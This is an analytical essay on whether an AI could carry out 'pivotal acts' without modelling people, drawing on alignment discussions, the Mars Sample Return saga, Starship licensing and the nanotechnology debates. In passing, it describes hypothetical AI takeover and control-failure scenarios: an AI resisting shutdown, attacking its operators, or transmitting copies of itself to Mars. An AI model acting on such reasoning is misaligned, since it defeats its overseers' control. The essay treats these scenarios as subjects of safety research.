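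Steve Byrnes, a safety researcher in the audience, asked for a plausible story about the third claim. It seemed to him that an AI that couldn't interact with people couldn't take over the world or solve all of alignment. Garrabrant had suggested using such an AI to work out how to scan brains. Byrnes found this helpful but not entirely convincing, and he wanted another example.

Garrabrant could not give a good example that used physics as it exists today, so he imagined different physics. Iterated amplification, the training method in which people work with AI assistants, approximates a process that would take more computing power than anyone has. In the full version, a person divides a question among copies of themselves, who divide it among further copies, and so on. Garrabrant considered the full version much safer than the approximation, and thought that only a lack of computing power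 and technology prevented people from running it. In his imagined physics, reversing one particular scrambling calculation somehow unlocks unlimited computing power. An AI that knew only computer science could reverse it, and its operators could then run the full version.

Nobody expects real physics to make things that easy. Garrabrant argued that whether technical knowledge is enough depends on which technologies are possible, and that nothing about intelligence itself rules it out. The operators in his imaginary world would also need very little from anyone else, since reversing a calculation requires no permits, suppliers or territory. The physical tasks that people actually propose need at least some of these.

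Ben Pace, who was relaying the audience's questions, thought a real technology could work. He said he could probably tell various stories in which someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 gained a strategic advantage, and that other advanced technologies might help too. Shah wanted to hear such a story, because he doubted it would be easy to tell a plausible one about anyone who wasn't already a big power.

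Two others in the audience raised further problems. Joe Collman pointed out that taking over the world would leave the danger from AI in place, and that making the world safe afterwards seemed to be the hard part. Donald Hobson imagined a magic map that let him blow up any city by pressing on it. He couldn't see how to use it to take over the world without massive collateral damage, and on reflection he couldn't see how to do it even with that damage.

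Hobson's map is a perfect physical capability. It never misses, nobody can intercept it, and using it takes no engineering. It still fails because destroying a city does not make anyone else do what the map's owner wants. The inventor of 1800 would have the same problem. He would have to guess whether Napoleon would give in after losing one city or fight on, and whether his own king would let him keep the bombs. A threat works only if its targets believe it and decide to yield, so a plan that relies on threats requires predicting how those targets will respond. The uploaded researchers, by contrast, can do their work whether or not anyone outside obeys them, and other people matter to the plan mainly as a possible obstacle.

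Pace agreed that the straightforward story with nuclear weapons sounded unethical. He suggested that an inventor might instead provide so much value to others that he ended up more or less in charge of the world's direction. This plan is kinder, but it still depends on customers wanting the product, rivals being unable to copy it and the government not nationalising it. Collman asked whether this would solve the safety problem or only put somebody in charge. Garrabrant answered by returning to the resource-intensive method that amplification approximates. If new technology made a safer way of building AI practical, it would change the problem itself, whoever was in charge.

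A year later, Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful and well-meaning AGIs would fail to stop dangerous ones in many scenarios. One reason is a human response, that people might not trust the good AGIs. Other reasons are that attack may be easier than defence and that the defenders may lack resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough, and thinks the only feasible path may involve extreme measures, such as using force to prevent anyone from creating AGI. Such measures would give many people a reason to resist.

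The second premise therefore looks strong for acts that must restrain other people and weaker for acts that give the operators something they can use in private, though even a private advantage has to last until they have used it.

### Does anyone have to see it coming?

A planner who cannot predict a reaction might wait for it and then adjust. Several DeepMind respondents leaned this way. The team disagreed more with the claim that a pivotal act is necessary than with almost anything else on Yudkowsky's list. They accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but not that a small group must do it with one sudden move. One respondent mostly agreed with the claim but objected to the word "act", since a strategy that people can understand and that unfolds at human speed is probably enough.

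Part of that disagreement concerns how well countries can cooperate. One crux in the survey is whether cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work. If cooperation is easier than that, nobody needs a decisive physical act, and it becomes less urgent to know whether one could be planned without knowledge of people. In a follow-up comment, the person who ran the survey was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation than a year earlier, because of progress on AI governance.

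Shah's more recent statements also favour adjustment. He now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said he expects AI to speed up technical safety research about as much as the rest of AI research. He is less sure about governance, which needs different skills and which officials may not want to hand to AI. He said that if the world changes radically, problems will come up that nobody anticipates today, and society will have to "flexibly react". He had no particular problems in mind, but thought it would be shocking if none needed a response from governments.

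He was not talking about human models in the interview, so he neither repeated nor withdrew his 2019 argument, but his remarks do limit it. If nobody can foresee some important consequences, no planner can anticipate every response, even with a model of people. A good forecast can reduce the number of surprises, but the planner still needs a way to handle the rest.

Planners can adjust to a reaction only if someone notices it in time, the earlier steps can be reversed or corrected, and somebody has the authority to change course. The faster and less reversible a plan is, the more its planners need to know beforehand. A government using lorries can switch to barges when villagers block the road, but a team that has disabled a rival state's computers cannot undo the act if the rival turns out to be angrier than expected.

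The operators need to know least about human reactions at the design stage, when a test can show whether the machine works and nobody outside the laboratory has anything to react to. During deployment, other people can stop the plan, but the operators can often list them, as the bridge builders can list the village, the police and the court. In the aftermath, there is no obvious limit to who might respond. More people have time to respond, they respond to one another as well as to the act, and some of them may not have held office or founded their companies when the operators made the plan. Collman's objection applies to this last stage, and it is much harder to answer than Shah's general doubt about plans that use a technical superpower.

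Even a team that plans to adjust as it goes has to expect some opposition, or it would not keep the barges ready. So the third premise holds if "anticipate" can mean a rough forecast by anybody, but not every pivotal task requires a detailed one.

### Does the AI have to do the predicting?

The first three premises could all be true of a plan in which the AI never thinks about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes the division of labour this requires. Before the AI starts, people (or other systems that don't model people) turn a useful goal into a precise task that has nothing to do with human affairs. The operators might decide they need a brain scanner, ask the AI only for the scanner, and deal with the ministry, the suppliers and the rival laboratories themselves. Shah left room for this kind of plan. One DeepMind respondent thought people could end the period of acute risk without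 an AGI doing it for them, and another thought people could do so with the help of narrow AI, without any AI having dangerous capabilities.

But those researchers' suggestions included using AI to help people cooperate, explain the risks of misaligned AI or improve regulation. An AI that knows only physics can do none of this, so their optimism about achieving safety without a sudden act does not extend to achieving it without human models.

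The division of labour works best when the AI hands over a design and does nothing more. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI that operates directly in the real world to need models of humans. If the government's AI drove the lorries as well as designed the bridge, it would meet children, strikers and police officers too quickly for any operator to keep up. A rule to stop the lorry whenever a person comes near would keep the villagers safe, but it would also let any villager halt the project by standing in the road.

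The operators must also understand what the AI has given them. They can forecast the reaction to a bridge because they know what it is for and who will notice it. Yudkowsky claims in his list that an AI's outputs pass through a huge and opaque world before they have their real consequences, so nobody can judge the consequences from the outputs. One DeepMind respondent strongly agreed. Another mostly agreed, but thought people might be able to judge a plan by checking the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky also claims that no output people can check is powerful enough to save the world. A respondent disagreed, arguing that checking an answer is easier than producing it. That is often true of a proof or a machine, but less clearly true of a plan with a political side, because checking such a plan means forecasting how people will react.

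A planner might also try to anticipate people without modelling anything specifically human. Decision theory and game theory describe how any agent with goals should act, and an AI could apply them to a government without knowing any history. In the 2021 discussion, a participant pointed out that such an AI might attack whoever was running it, even if it didn't know they were human. Garrabrant found the prospect of an AI thinking about agents in general scary, though less so than one thinking about humans. Shah said that builders who want to exclude the reasoning an AI could use to betray them should probably exclude reasoning about agents too. Garrabrant also worried that an AI might be unable to do anything very powerful without thinking about agents, which would defeat many plans for keeping knowledge of agents out of it.

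There may be no suitable plan for the operators. Yudkowsky holds that nobody has named an act that people could not already carry out themselves, that would stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform. The critic who prefers distributed processes to single acts agrees. But the claim was among those that most divided the DeepMind team, and one respondent thought there may be technical solutions that do not need a powerful general-purpose agent. Yudkowsky's claim is about how powerful the AI must be, and a very powerful AI might still know little about people. But Shah would bet against anyone taking over the world with scientific knowledge alone, except in some fairly strange scenarios. He thought 99 per cent confidence was probably a bit too high.

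## Could a Mars mission be planned as a purely physical problem?

None of the main writers on pivotal acts proposes a space mission as one, and nobody appears to have used a space mission to argue about human models. Mars is still the most favourable case for planning without predicting human responses, because it has no inhabitants. If a Mars mission depends on those responses, a task in a populated place probably does too.

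### What physics settles

The timing of a Mars launch depends on the planets' orbits. Earth goes around the Sun in about 365 days and Mars in 687, so they return to the same relative position every 1/(1/365.25 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days, or about 26 months. Around each of these times there is a launch window of a few weeks, when a spacecraft can leave for Mars on comparatively little propellant and coast there in seven to nine months.

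The rocket equation, Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁), gives the amount of propellant a craft needs. Δv is the required change in speed, vₑ is the speed of the engine's exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the craft's masses before and after the burn. Leaving low Earth orbit for Mars takes a change of roughly 3.6 kilometres per second. If the exhaust leaves at 3.7 kilometres per second, the craft must be about 2.65 times as heavy before the burn as after it. A craft that weighs 100 tonnes after the burn needs about 165 tonnes of propellant.

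Landing is harder, but the calculation still doesn't involve human behavior. The Martian atmosphere is thick enough to burn up an unprotected craft but too thin for parachutes alone to set a heavy one down gently. Radio signals take 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, so nobody on Earth can steer the descent. The craft must land itself, using a plan that engineers worked out from masses, temperatures and air densities.

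An AI has already solved a small problem of this kind. On 10 December 2025, in the second of two demonstrations, the Perseverance rover followed a route planned by Anthropic's Claude models. Engineers at NASA JPL, which operates the rover, gave the models the same images and terrain data that human planners use, and the models chose the waypoints, the fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a check of the route modelled more than 500,000 variables, and the engineers expect the method to halve their planning time.

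The task involved rocks, slopes and wheels, and no human responses. The demonstration shows that engineers can separate a problem from human affairs before giving it to an AI, as Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal requires. But Claude learned from human writing, so the demonstration doesn't show that an AI ignorant of people could have done the work.

### How two missions lost their support

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 and has since filled more than 30 tubes with samples. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) planned to fetch them in a mission called Mars Sample Return. A lander would collect the tubes and launch them into Mars orbit on a small rocket, and an orbiter would pick them up and send them to Earth. In *Experts push back against cancellation of NASA's Mars sample return project*, Victoria Hamilton, who chairs a forum of Mars scientists that advises NASA,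 says that the last two ten-yearly reviews by the US National Academies made the mission their top priority for planetary missions.

By 2024 the estimated cost had grown to about $11 billion, according to 24 Канал's *Зразки з Марса ніколи не повернуться*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the journal *Science*. Under that plan, the samples would not have arrived until 2040. NASA then proposed two cheaper versions, at $6.6 billion to $7.7 billion and $5.8 billion to $7.1 billion, and intended to choose between them in the second half of 2026.

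On 6 January 2026, lawmakers in Congress wrote in a report on their spending agreement that it "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program". The House passed the bill on 8 January and the Senate a week later. Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead* reports that the bill kept $110 million for Mars technology, including landing systems. It cut NASA's science budget by only 1 per cent, although the White House had asked for a 47 per cent cut. A forecaster who correctly expected Congress to protect NASA's science would therefore still have been wrong about this mission.

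NASA's Mars Sample Return mission ended partly because of engineering problems. Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China* notes that the technology was still unclear and that nobody could be sure of the estimates because the mission was unprecedented. But Congress also decided that even about $7 billion was too much, and another legislature might have funded it.

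NASA revived the idea in November 2026, when it announced a new study of ways to retrieve the samples. The study is expected to begin in January 2027 and report in the winter of 2027–28, according to *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home*. On 12 November a Senate subcommittee published its own terms for supporting the mission, including an instruction to treat sample return as "a proving ground for human exploration rather than as a standalone science mission" (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

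Bruce Jakosky, a planetary scientist, had been making a similar case, that the samples would help planners understand the danger to astronauts from toxic soil and fine dust. The argument used for the mission may determine whether anyone pays to collect the tubes, even though the tubes are the same either way. An AI limited to physics would have no reason to prefer one description of the mission to another.

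The subcommittee's support does not provide any money yet. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) expects a new Congress, with more than 125 new members, to decide NASA's 2027 budget after the elections of 3 November. If the NASA study finishes on time, about a year will remain before the launch window at the end of 2028. A mission designed after the study would probably have to wait for the next window, in early 2031.

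24 Канал reports that ESA may respond to the cancellation by turning its orbiter into a separate mission. That would make the original plan harder or more expensive to revive. China plans to launch its own sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, in 2028 and bring back about 500 grams of Martian material in 2031, according to UA.News' *NASA launches initiative to return samples from Mars*. Tianwen-3 faces the same physical problem under a different government, but it hasn't flown yet, so it is too early to say that China's institutions have served it better.

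The war in Ukraine delayed Europe's Rosalind Franklin Mars rover. ESA and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, had planned to launch it in September 2022 on a Russian rocket, with a Russian-built lander. Failed parachute tests had contributed to an earlier postponement, but by early 2022 the rover itself was almost ready. Russia invaded Ukraine that February, and ESA suspended the partnership in March. The rover is now due to launch in 2028, three launch windows later than planned.

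NASA took over several of Russia's tasks, which made the rover dependent on another foreign government. El Badil's *استمرار تعاون ناسا والوكالة الأوروبية في مسبار روزاليند فرانكلين* reports that NASA is providing the launch, braking rockets and a scientific instrument. The Trump administration tried to end NASA's role, but Congress approved enough money to secure the 2028 launch.

No calculation about the rover could have predicted the invasion. ESA's managers could have protected the mission without predicting it, by keeping a second rocket and lander in reserve. But those would have been very expensive, and ESA would have paid for them only if somebody believed the partnership might fail. ESA's own officials could have made that coarse prediction without help from an AI.

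### Permission to launch

A company that can pay for its own mission still needs a government's permission. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds all the major spacefaring states, makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. Article VI requires the state to authorise and continuously supervise their activities. Article IX requires a state to consult others before starting an activity that it has reason to believe could interfere harmfully with theirs. Other states can also request consultations. They cannot veto the activity, but consultations take time and their outcome depends on diplomacy.

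Article IX also requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, publishes planetary protection guidelines on how to do this. A Mars lander that isn't looking for life is usually allowed up to 300,000 bacterial spores on its surfaces. An AI designing the lander can use this figure as the bridge-building AI used the traffic load, without knowing who chose it or why. But engineers cannot sterilise astronauts, so before people land on Mars, governments will have to decide how much contamination to accept.

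In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is developing a very large rocket called Starship to take people to Mars. In September 2024 the company complained that it had been ready for a fifth test flight since early August and was still waiting for the FAA. The FAA granted the licence on 12 October, and Starship flew the next day. The FAA had been examining changes to the flight plan and their environmental effects, so the wait was partly due to the supervision that the treaty requires. According to the Deccan Herald, Musk still complains that rules and regulators are frustrating his Mars project.

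By November 2026 SpaceX was preparing for a fifteenth test flight, and the dispute was now about how often Starship may fly. The calendar published alongside Smith's article lists the flight for 13 November and FAA meetings four days later on allowing more launches from Starbase, SpaceX's site in Texas. These are "scoping" meetings, where members of the public suggest what an environmental review should cover, so the review is still at an early stage.

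The number of launches matters for Mars because other Starships must refuel the ship in orbit before it can leave. If this took ten refuelling flights, a figure chosen only for illustration, each departure would use 11 launches. In May 2025 the FAA set a limit of 25 launches a year at Starbase, enough for two such departures if SpaceX launched nothing else there. The people at those meetings can therefore affect how many ships leave in a given window, even though physics determines how many refuelling flights each ship needs.

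Large rockets also make other governments suspicious, because a rocket that can put a heavy load into space can be adapted to carry a warhead. North Korea has described some of its launches as peaceful satellite missions, but in 2009 the UN Security Council demanded in Resolution 1874 that it carry out no launch using ballistic missile technology. NASA would not face the same reaction if it launched an identical rocket. A team that announced a Mars programme while secretly developing a powerful AI could expect more suspicion than an ordinary space agency, especially if other governments found out about the AI.

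### What a missed window costs

A short dispute can cause a long delay if it falls during a launch window. Suppose a rocket is ready when a one-month window opens, but a court suspends its licence for that month. The next opportunity comes about 26 months later. The same suspension six months earlier would not have delayed the launch, provided the schedule had a month to spare.

Now suppose that a mission has a 30 per cent chance of missing each launch window for institutional reasons such as lawsuits, budget disputes and broken partnerships, independently of the other windows. The 30 per cent is illustrative, not taken from mission records. The mission uses the first window with probability 0.7, the second with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and so on. On average it misses 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, windows. With windows 26 months apart, the expected delay is about 11 months. This average combines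 the 70 per cent of missions that leave on time with the 30 per cent that are delayed, by an average of 37 months.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A programme that misses a window must pay its staff for two more years, and its opponents gain an argument against it. The next table compares the simple case with two others, also invented. In one, the chance of missing a window rises to 60 per cent after the first miss. In the other, the mission still has a 30 per cent chance of missing each window, but a third of those misses end the programme.

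| What happens at each window | Missions that eventually fly | Average slip of those that fly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of a miss, independent each time | 100% | 11 months |
| 30% chance of a first miss, then 60% each time | 100% | 20 months |
| 20% chance of a miss, 10% chance of cancellation | 87.5% | 6.5 months |

The last row has the shortest average slip because one mission in eight is cancelled, and those are the missions that would have waited longest. A planner who looked only at the delays of completed missions would think this world was the easiest of the three. Mars Sample Return, for example, would be missing from those figures.

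Using a single percentage also means treating disputes as random events. Launch window dates are public, so anyone who wants something from the programme can see when a delay would do the most harm. A supplier renegotiating its contract has more power a month before the launch than a month after it. Planners who rely on past averages will underestimate this risk, because the other side can choose when to press its demands. To allow for that, planners have to consider what the supplier wants and knows, which requires a human model, though not a very detailed one.

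Engineers can sometimes make the launch window less strict. NASA's two small ESCAPADE probes left Earth in November 2025, about a year after the usual window. Their designers had found a route that let the probes wait roughly 1.5 million kilometres from Earth until the planets lined up again in late 2026. A physics-only AI might be very good at finding such routes. These routes would help if a dispute delayed a launch by a few months, but not if a legislature refused to pay for the rocket.

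### Once the craft has landed

If the aim is only to put a machine on Mars, the period after landing is the easiest stage. Nobody can travel there to dismantle the machine, nobody lives nearby to object to it, and it will stay there without further effort. Useful work does need continued support, because a government that cannot reach a rover can still stop paying the people who operate it.

A crew makes this stage much harder. The astronauts would spend about two and a half years away, most of it travelling or waiting on Mars for the planets to line up for the return. Planners can calculate some of their needs, such as oxygen, food and protection from radiation, without any psychology. But planners must also judge whether a small group will cooperate when tired, frightened or bored, and whether the astronauts will obey instructions that take up to 22 minutes to reach them.

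Researchers tried to study this in the Mars500 experiment in Moscow, where six men lived in a sealed mock spacecraft for 520 days in 2010 and 2011. The men reacted very differently to the same confinement, and two of them accounted for most of the conflicts the crew reported. Planners choosing a crew therefore need to predict how particular people will behave, rather than how an average astronaut would, and those people could get hurt if the prediction is wrong. Human psychologists could make these predictions, but an AI controlling the ship would still have to respond to the crew's behaviour during the flight, when advice from Earth might come too late.

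The public will also respond to what happens to the crew. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, the United States did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. A similar pause in a Mars programme would be longer than the interval between launch windows. Mars is the favourable case because nobody lives there. A permanent settlement would remove that advantage, since its inhabitants could make demands of their own or refuse to follow the founders' plan.

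### Would reaching Mars be pivotal?

Musk hopes that a settlement on Mars, which he has called life insurance for life as a whole, would preserve human consciousness if civilisation on Earth collapsed. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he thinks intelligent life beyond Earth is very unlikely. On that view, a disaster on Earth might leave the universe without any intelligent life. Rogelberg (2026) describes this belief about extraterrestrial life as the framework for Musk's businesses.

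A self-sufficient Mars settlement could meet Yudkowsky's original definition of a pivotal act if it survived an asteroid strike that killed everyone on Earth, because its survival would make an enormous difference a billion years later. Whether it would protect anyone from AI is a separate question, which Musk discussed at SpaceX's rocket factory with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Published accounts of the conversation differ, though it is often retold as Hassabis telling Musk that AI would simply follow him to Mars.

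In *Vanity Fair*'s 2017 version, whose opening Taylor reproduces, Musk raises the danger of AI. He says it is one reason to colonise Mars, which would be a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replies that AI would follow people there. In *The New York Times*'s version, as quoted by Gizmodo, Hassabis raises the danger. He says the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow, and Musk, who had not thought of this, is speechless.

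In Isaacson's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), Hassabis also tells Musk to add AI to his list of threats, but Isaacson doesn't mention AI following anyone to Mars. Musk thinks silently for almost a minute, then invests $5 million in DeepMind so that he can monitor its work. Windows Central reports Hassabis's own retelling in *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work*, in which he asked, "What if AI was the thing that went wrong?"

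So the conversation almost certainly happened, and two of the accounts include the remark about AI following people. It is uncertain who first mentioned AI. The conversation was probably in 2012, the year Isaacson and the *Times* give. Windows Central gives 2014, but Isaacson says Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google announced its purchase of the company in January 2014.

*Vanity Fair* adds that Musk believes AI would not follow people to Mars in some scenarios. He may be right about some of them. An AI might help someone start a war or release a disease on Earth but have no goals of its own that extended to Mars. A settlement that could survive without supplies might then outlast the disaster. But an AI that wanted to remove every possible rival might follow, because the journey is a problem in physics, probably the subject it would find easiest. It might not need a rocket, since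 the settlers would depend on computers and presumably stay in radio contact with Earth, so the AI could try to send itself or a copy as data.

A settlement would also take a long time to become self-sufficient, if it ever did. The science writer Becker, in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, argues that Musk's plan will fail because Mars has too little gravity, too much radiation, almost no air and poisonous soil. Better engineering might solve some of these problems. Until then, the settlers would need regular deliveries from Earth, and a disaster that ended the deliveries would eventually kill them as well.

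Even a Mars settlement that worked perfectly would not stop anyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI, because developers would still have their computers and their reasons to compete. It would improve the chance that some people survived. Musk has not relied on a settlement alone. When Isaacson visited him in 2023, he said that getting to Mars had become far more pressing, but he was also starting an AI company, xAI, because he wanted to make AI safe. Eight years earlier he had helped found OpenAI, partly to counter Google, and both companies joined the competition that worried him.

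To turn the refuge into a pivotal act against AI, the settlers would need to restrain developers on Earth from at least 55 million kilometres away. They might threaten the developers, bargain with them or disable their hardware. Governments and firms could resist any of these, so Mars's lack of inhabitants would no longer simplify the plan.

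## Does designing nanotechnology need less knowledge of people than using it?

An AI that only hands over a design or a finished device avoids many of the difficulties of a Mars settlement, because its work ends there and people decide what to do next. The usual example is nanotechnology, which is on Yudkowsky's list of pivotal acts and whose hardest problems seem to lie in physics and chemistry. A machine that builds molecules to order would work the same way for any owner, but its effect on the world would depend on who owned it and what they wanted.

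### Building things atom by atom

In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes trillions of molecules, which collide at random until enough of them have reacted. In atomically precise manufacturing, a machine would instead hold each molecule in a chosen position and push it against another, so that a bond forms where the designer wants it. By repeating this step billions of times, the machine could in principle build a flawless material, a very small computer or a copy of itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out detailed designs in *Nanosystems* (1992).

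Living cells already build in a similar way. The ribosome, a molecular machine in every cell, joins amino acids into proteins in the order that a gene specifies. Yudkowsky argues partly from such examples that nanotechnology is possible. A protein's shape depends mostly on attractions between its parts that are much weaker than covalent bonds like those in diamond, so he expects that engineers could build tougher equivalents of living cells. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a sceptical investigation of the field, he appears to have invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for these. He has since mostly switched to "covalently bonded", because people respond to "diamondoid" by objecting that nobody knows how to make such a thing chemically.

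In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat to control all the atoms in a reaction and would stick to the ones they moved. Drexler replied that enzymes guide reactions without any fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make a crystal of silicon. Their published debate ended in 2003 without agreement. The ribosome shows that molecular machines can exist, but not that they can build with hard, dry materials.

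Experiments so far have been small. In 1989 researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, and others have since removed and replaced single atoms on a silicon surface. These instruments are slow, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a machine that builds large, useful objects one molecule at a time.

Simulation is also difficult. The head of one nanotechnology company has complained that existing programs are far too imprecise to plan the movements. In sufficiently precise programs, computing time would grow with the seventh power of the problem's size, so a problem twice as large would take 2⁷ = 128 times as long. A very capable AI might find better approximations, but it would probably still need laboratory experiments.

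### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky uses a smaller manufacturing task to separate the difficulty of controlling a capable AI from questions of ethics. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast conversation published by his institute, MIRI, he asks for two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level. An AI would have to invent new biotechnology to make them, but the task is clearly possible and raises no deep moral question. He thinks it still contains almost all of the alignment problem. An AI trying to make success as certain as possible might prevent anyone from switching it off, build other superintelligences to help, or put "giant fortresses" around the strawberries.

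Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, adds that the AI must then do nothing else. He says that copying the cells requires a capable AI, and that getting strawberries rather than some other product shows that the builders can direct it. If the AI then stops, either it accepts correction or it has learned what people mean by doing nothing, which Soares regards as a delicate human intuition.

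The task therefore involves people, but only through the words "nothing else". Taken literally, this condition is impossible to meet, because the AI must get its atoms from somewhere and will warm the room. When a critic raised this, a defender of the problem replied that the operators could put everything the AI needs in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary. The AI would then have to avoid steering the large-scale state of the world. A stadium's walls are much easier to specify than a human intuition, but they don't by themselves stop an AI from acting beyond them.

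Another critic suspects that the strawberry problem is harder than the alignment task people need to solve. About 1.8 people die every second, so an AI that cared about them would not stop after making two strawberries. An AI that knew nothing about people would lack that reason to continue, but the critic also doubts that training could produce any highly intelligent system that completes one task and stops.

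One commenter suggested that people might do the job without AI by growing the strawberries away from the plant, from genetically identical ovules, and controlling their cell divisions with light. The commenter guessed that this would take a thousand researchers a hundred years, because it depends more on millions of small facts about strawberries than on any single insight. An AI might need fewer experiments, but it could not work out all those facts from the laws of physics.

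Nobody would oppose making the strawberries, because they can stay beside the factory that makes them and nobody loses anything when they appear. Nanotechnology for a pivotal act could start in the same stadium, but it would have to change something outside it.

### From the laboratory to the open air

Designing a machine that assembles molecules does not seem to require thinking about minds, because chemical bonds form the same way no matter who will own the product. Some people doubt that an AI could design the technology for a pivotal act without such thinking. Yudkowsky's case for nanotechnology only partly answers them, because it concerns what physics allows, not what a particular act would need.

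Garrabrant made a similar point about iterated amplification in his 2021 discussion with Shah. Donald Hobson suggested that if the method put two strawberries on a plate without destroying the world, it would be because the people inside it supplied values too obvious for anyone to mention. Garrabrant partly agreed, but thought the method should work almost as well on a physics problem if well-intentioned aliens replaced the people. On a social problem, the aliens would need someone to tell them how human societies work.

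The laboratory needs people to order chemicals, run the instruments and pay the rent, but the operators can deal with them. The operators must also decide whether the finished machine can copy itself anywhere or only with an ingredient that they alone can make. Requiring the ingredient would make a stolen machine much less useful. Somebody has to think about thieves to see the need for this requirement, but the AI receives it only as another line in a chemical specification.

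Deployment is harder if the machines leave the laboratory. Yudkowsky's best-known example is a swarm of self-replicating machines that work in the open air and destroy only GPUs, the chips on which most advanced AI runs. He uses it to illustrate how powerful a pivotal act must be. He says he doesn't plan to do it, partly because the machines would have to cope with all the complications of the open world, which would take a lot of alignment work. They would have to cross the Earth's surface, avoid bacteria and spare both people and vital infrastructure.

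Part of that work requires knowledge of human bodies rather than minds. To avoid injuring people, a machine must recognise them and predict how heat or poison would affect them. A behaviourist genie could learn this, because the restriction Arbital describes applies to models of minds. Protecting property is harder, because measuring a steel fence doesn't reveal whether its owner would mind losing it, and a hospital's backup generator looks like an idle engine. People would also react to the machines. A farmer who found them multiplying in the soil might burn the field, and a government might conclude that a foreign power had attacked it. The machines would encounter millions of people at once, too many for the operators to advise on every case.

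A device that stays in one building raises far fewer of these problems. How much operators have to predict about people's responses depends more on how far they let the machines spread than on the chemistry. If they used molecular manufacturing only to make fast computers or a brain scanner, they would deal with roughly the same people as the owners of a chemical plant, such as inspectors, suppliers and anxious neighbours.

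### Who uses the machine afterwards

Once a molecular factory exists, other people will want one. Suppose each factory can build a copy of itself in a day (an invented figure). One stolen factory could become 2³⁰, or about a billion, in 30 days if the thieves had enough energy and materials. So ordinary security, which keeps most thieves out most of the time, would not be good enough.

Even with the most advanced nanotechnology, deliberate abuse may be a greater danger than an accident in which machines multiply out of control. Existing weapons monitoring would probably not detect someone developing nanotechnology weapons. An automated monitoring system might, but rival states would have to trust it, so there is a case for designing it openly. Whether they would let it into their laboratories is a political question. Regulators also have to decide what nanotechnology factories may make, and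 a design that is safe in a licensed hospital may not be safe in every home.

Kumar and Garrabrant's question of how a solved manufacturing problem becomes a better future is about using nanotechnology. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that giving everyone, or a few people, access to a superintelligent system that does not represent their values would not obviously produce a future that people value. The paper connects this with what Wei Dai calls the human safety problem, the worry that people may not use great new powers safely.

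Even an inventor who knows people well can misjudge what they will do with an invention. Thomas Edison built the phonograph in 1877, and the following year he published a list of ten uses for it, with dictating letters first and reproducing music fourth. From 1888 the North American Phonograph Company leased the machines to offices for dictation, but business was poor, and the company failed in 1894. In November 1889, one of its regional managers installed a coin-operated phonograph in a San Francisco saloon to play music. It took in more than $1,000 in about six months, at five cents a play. Entertainment became the phonograph's main business.

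Edison had thought of music but misjudged how much it would matter. His mistake cost investors money, but customers could choose another use, and nobody had to undo anything. A single case can't show how often inventors are wrong, and this one is memorable because Edison was wrong. But it suggests that operators who know a great deal about people could still be wrong about what a molecular factory would be used for. If the first popular use was a weapon, they might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

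### Turning Jupiter into a computer

One answer to Kumar and Garrabrant's question is to use the new technology only to obtain more human thought. In the discussion with Shah, Garrabrant gave a concrete example of such a plan, though he called it silly. The plan was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run a literal HCH. HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the full version of iterated amplification, a tree of people who consult copies of themselves.

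The tree grows quickly. If each person consults ten copies and the tree has ten levels, it contains 1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people. If each of them thinks for an hour, the answer at the top draws on about 127,000 years of thought. Max Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that even a very simple simulation of one human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs. At that rate, running the whole tree at once would take about 22 trillion GPUs, which helps explain why Garrabrant referred to a planet.

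An AI could help with this plan while knowing mainly about planets, computers and brain tissue. The emulated people, software copies running on the computer, would bring their own knowledge of what people want, how governments behave and when to believe a promise. They could work on alignment and advise the operators on how to deal with the rest of the world. Garrabrant accepted that this only postpones the problem of getting human values into the future, and Shah was content to postpone it.

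Hobson asked why the plan needed a tree. He suggested instead letting uploaded safety researchers live in a virtual village for a hundred years while five minutes passed outside. This would require running them about 10.5 million times faster than normal, compared with 10,000 times in Yudkowsky's example. Garrabrant thought the two ideas were similar.

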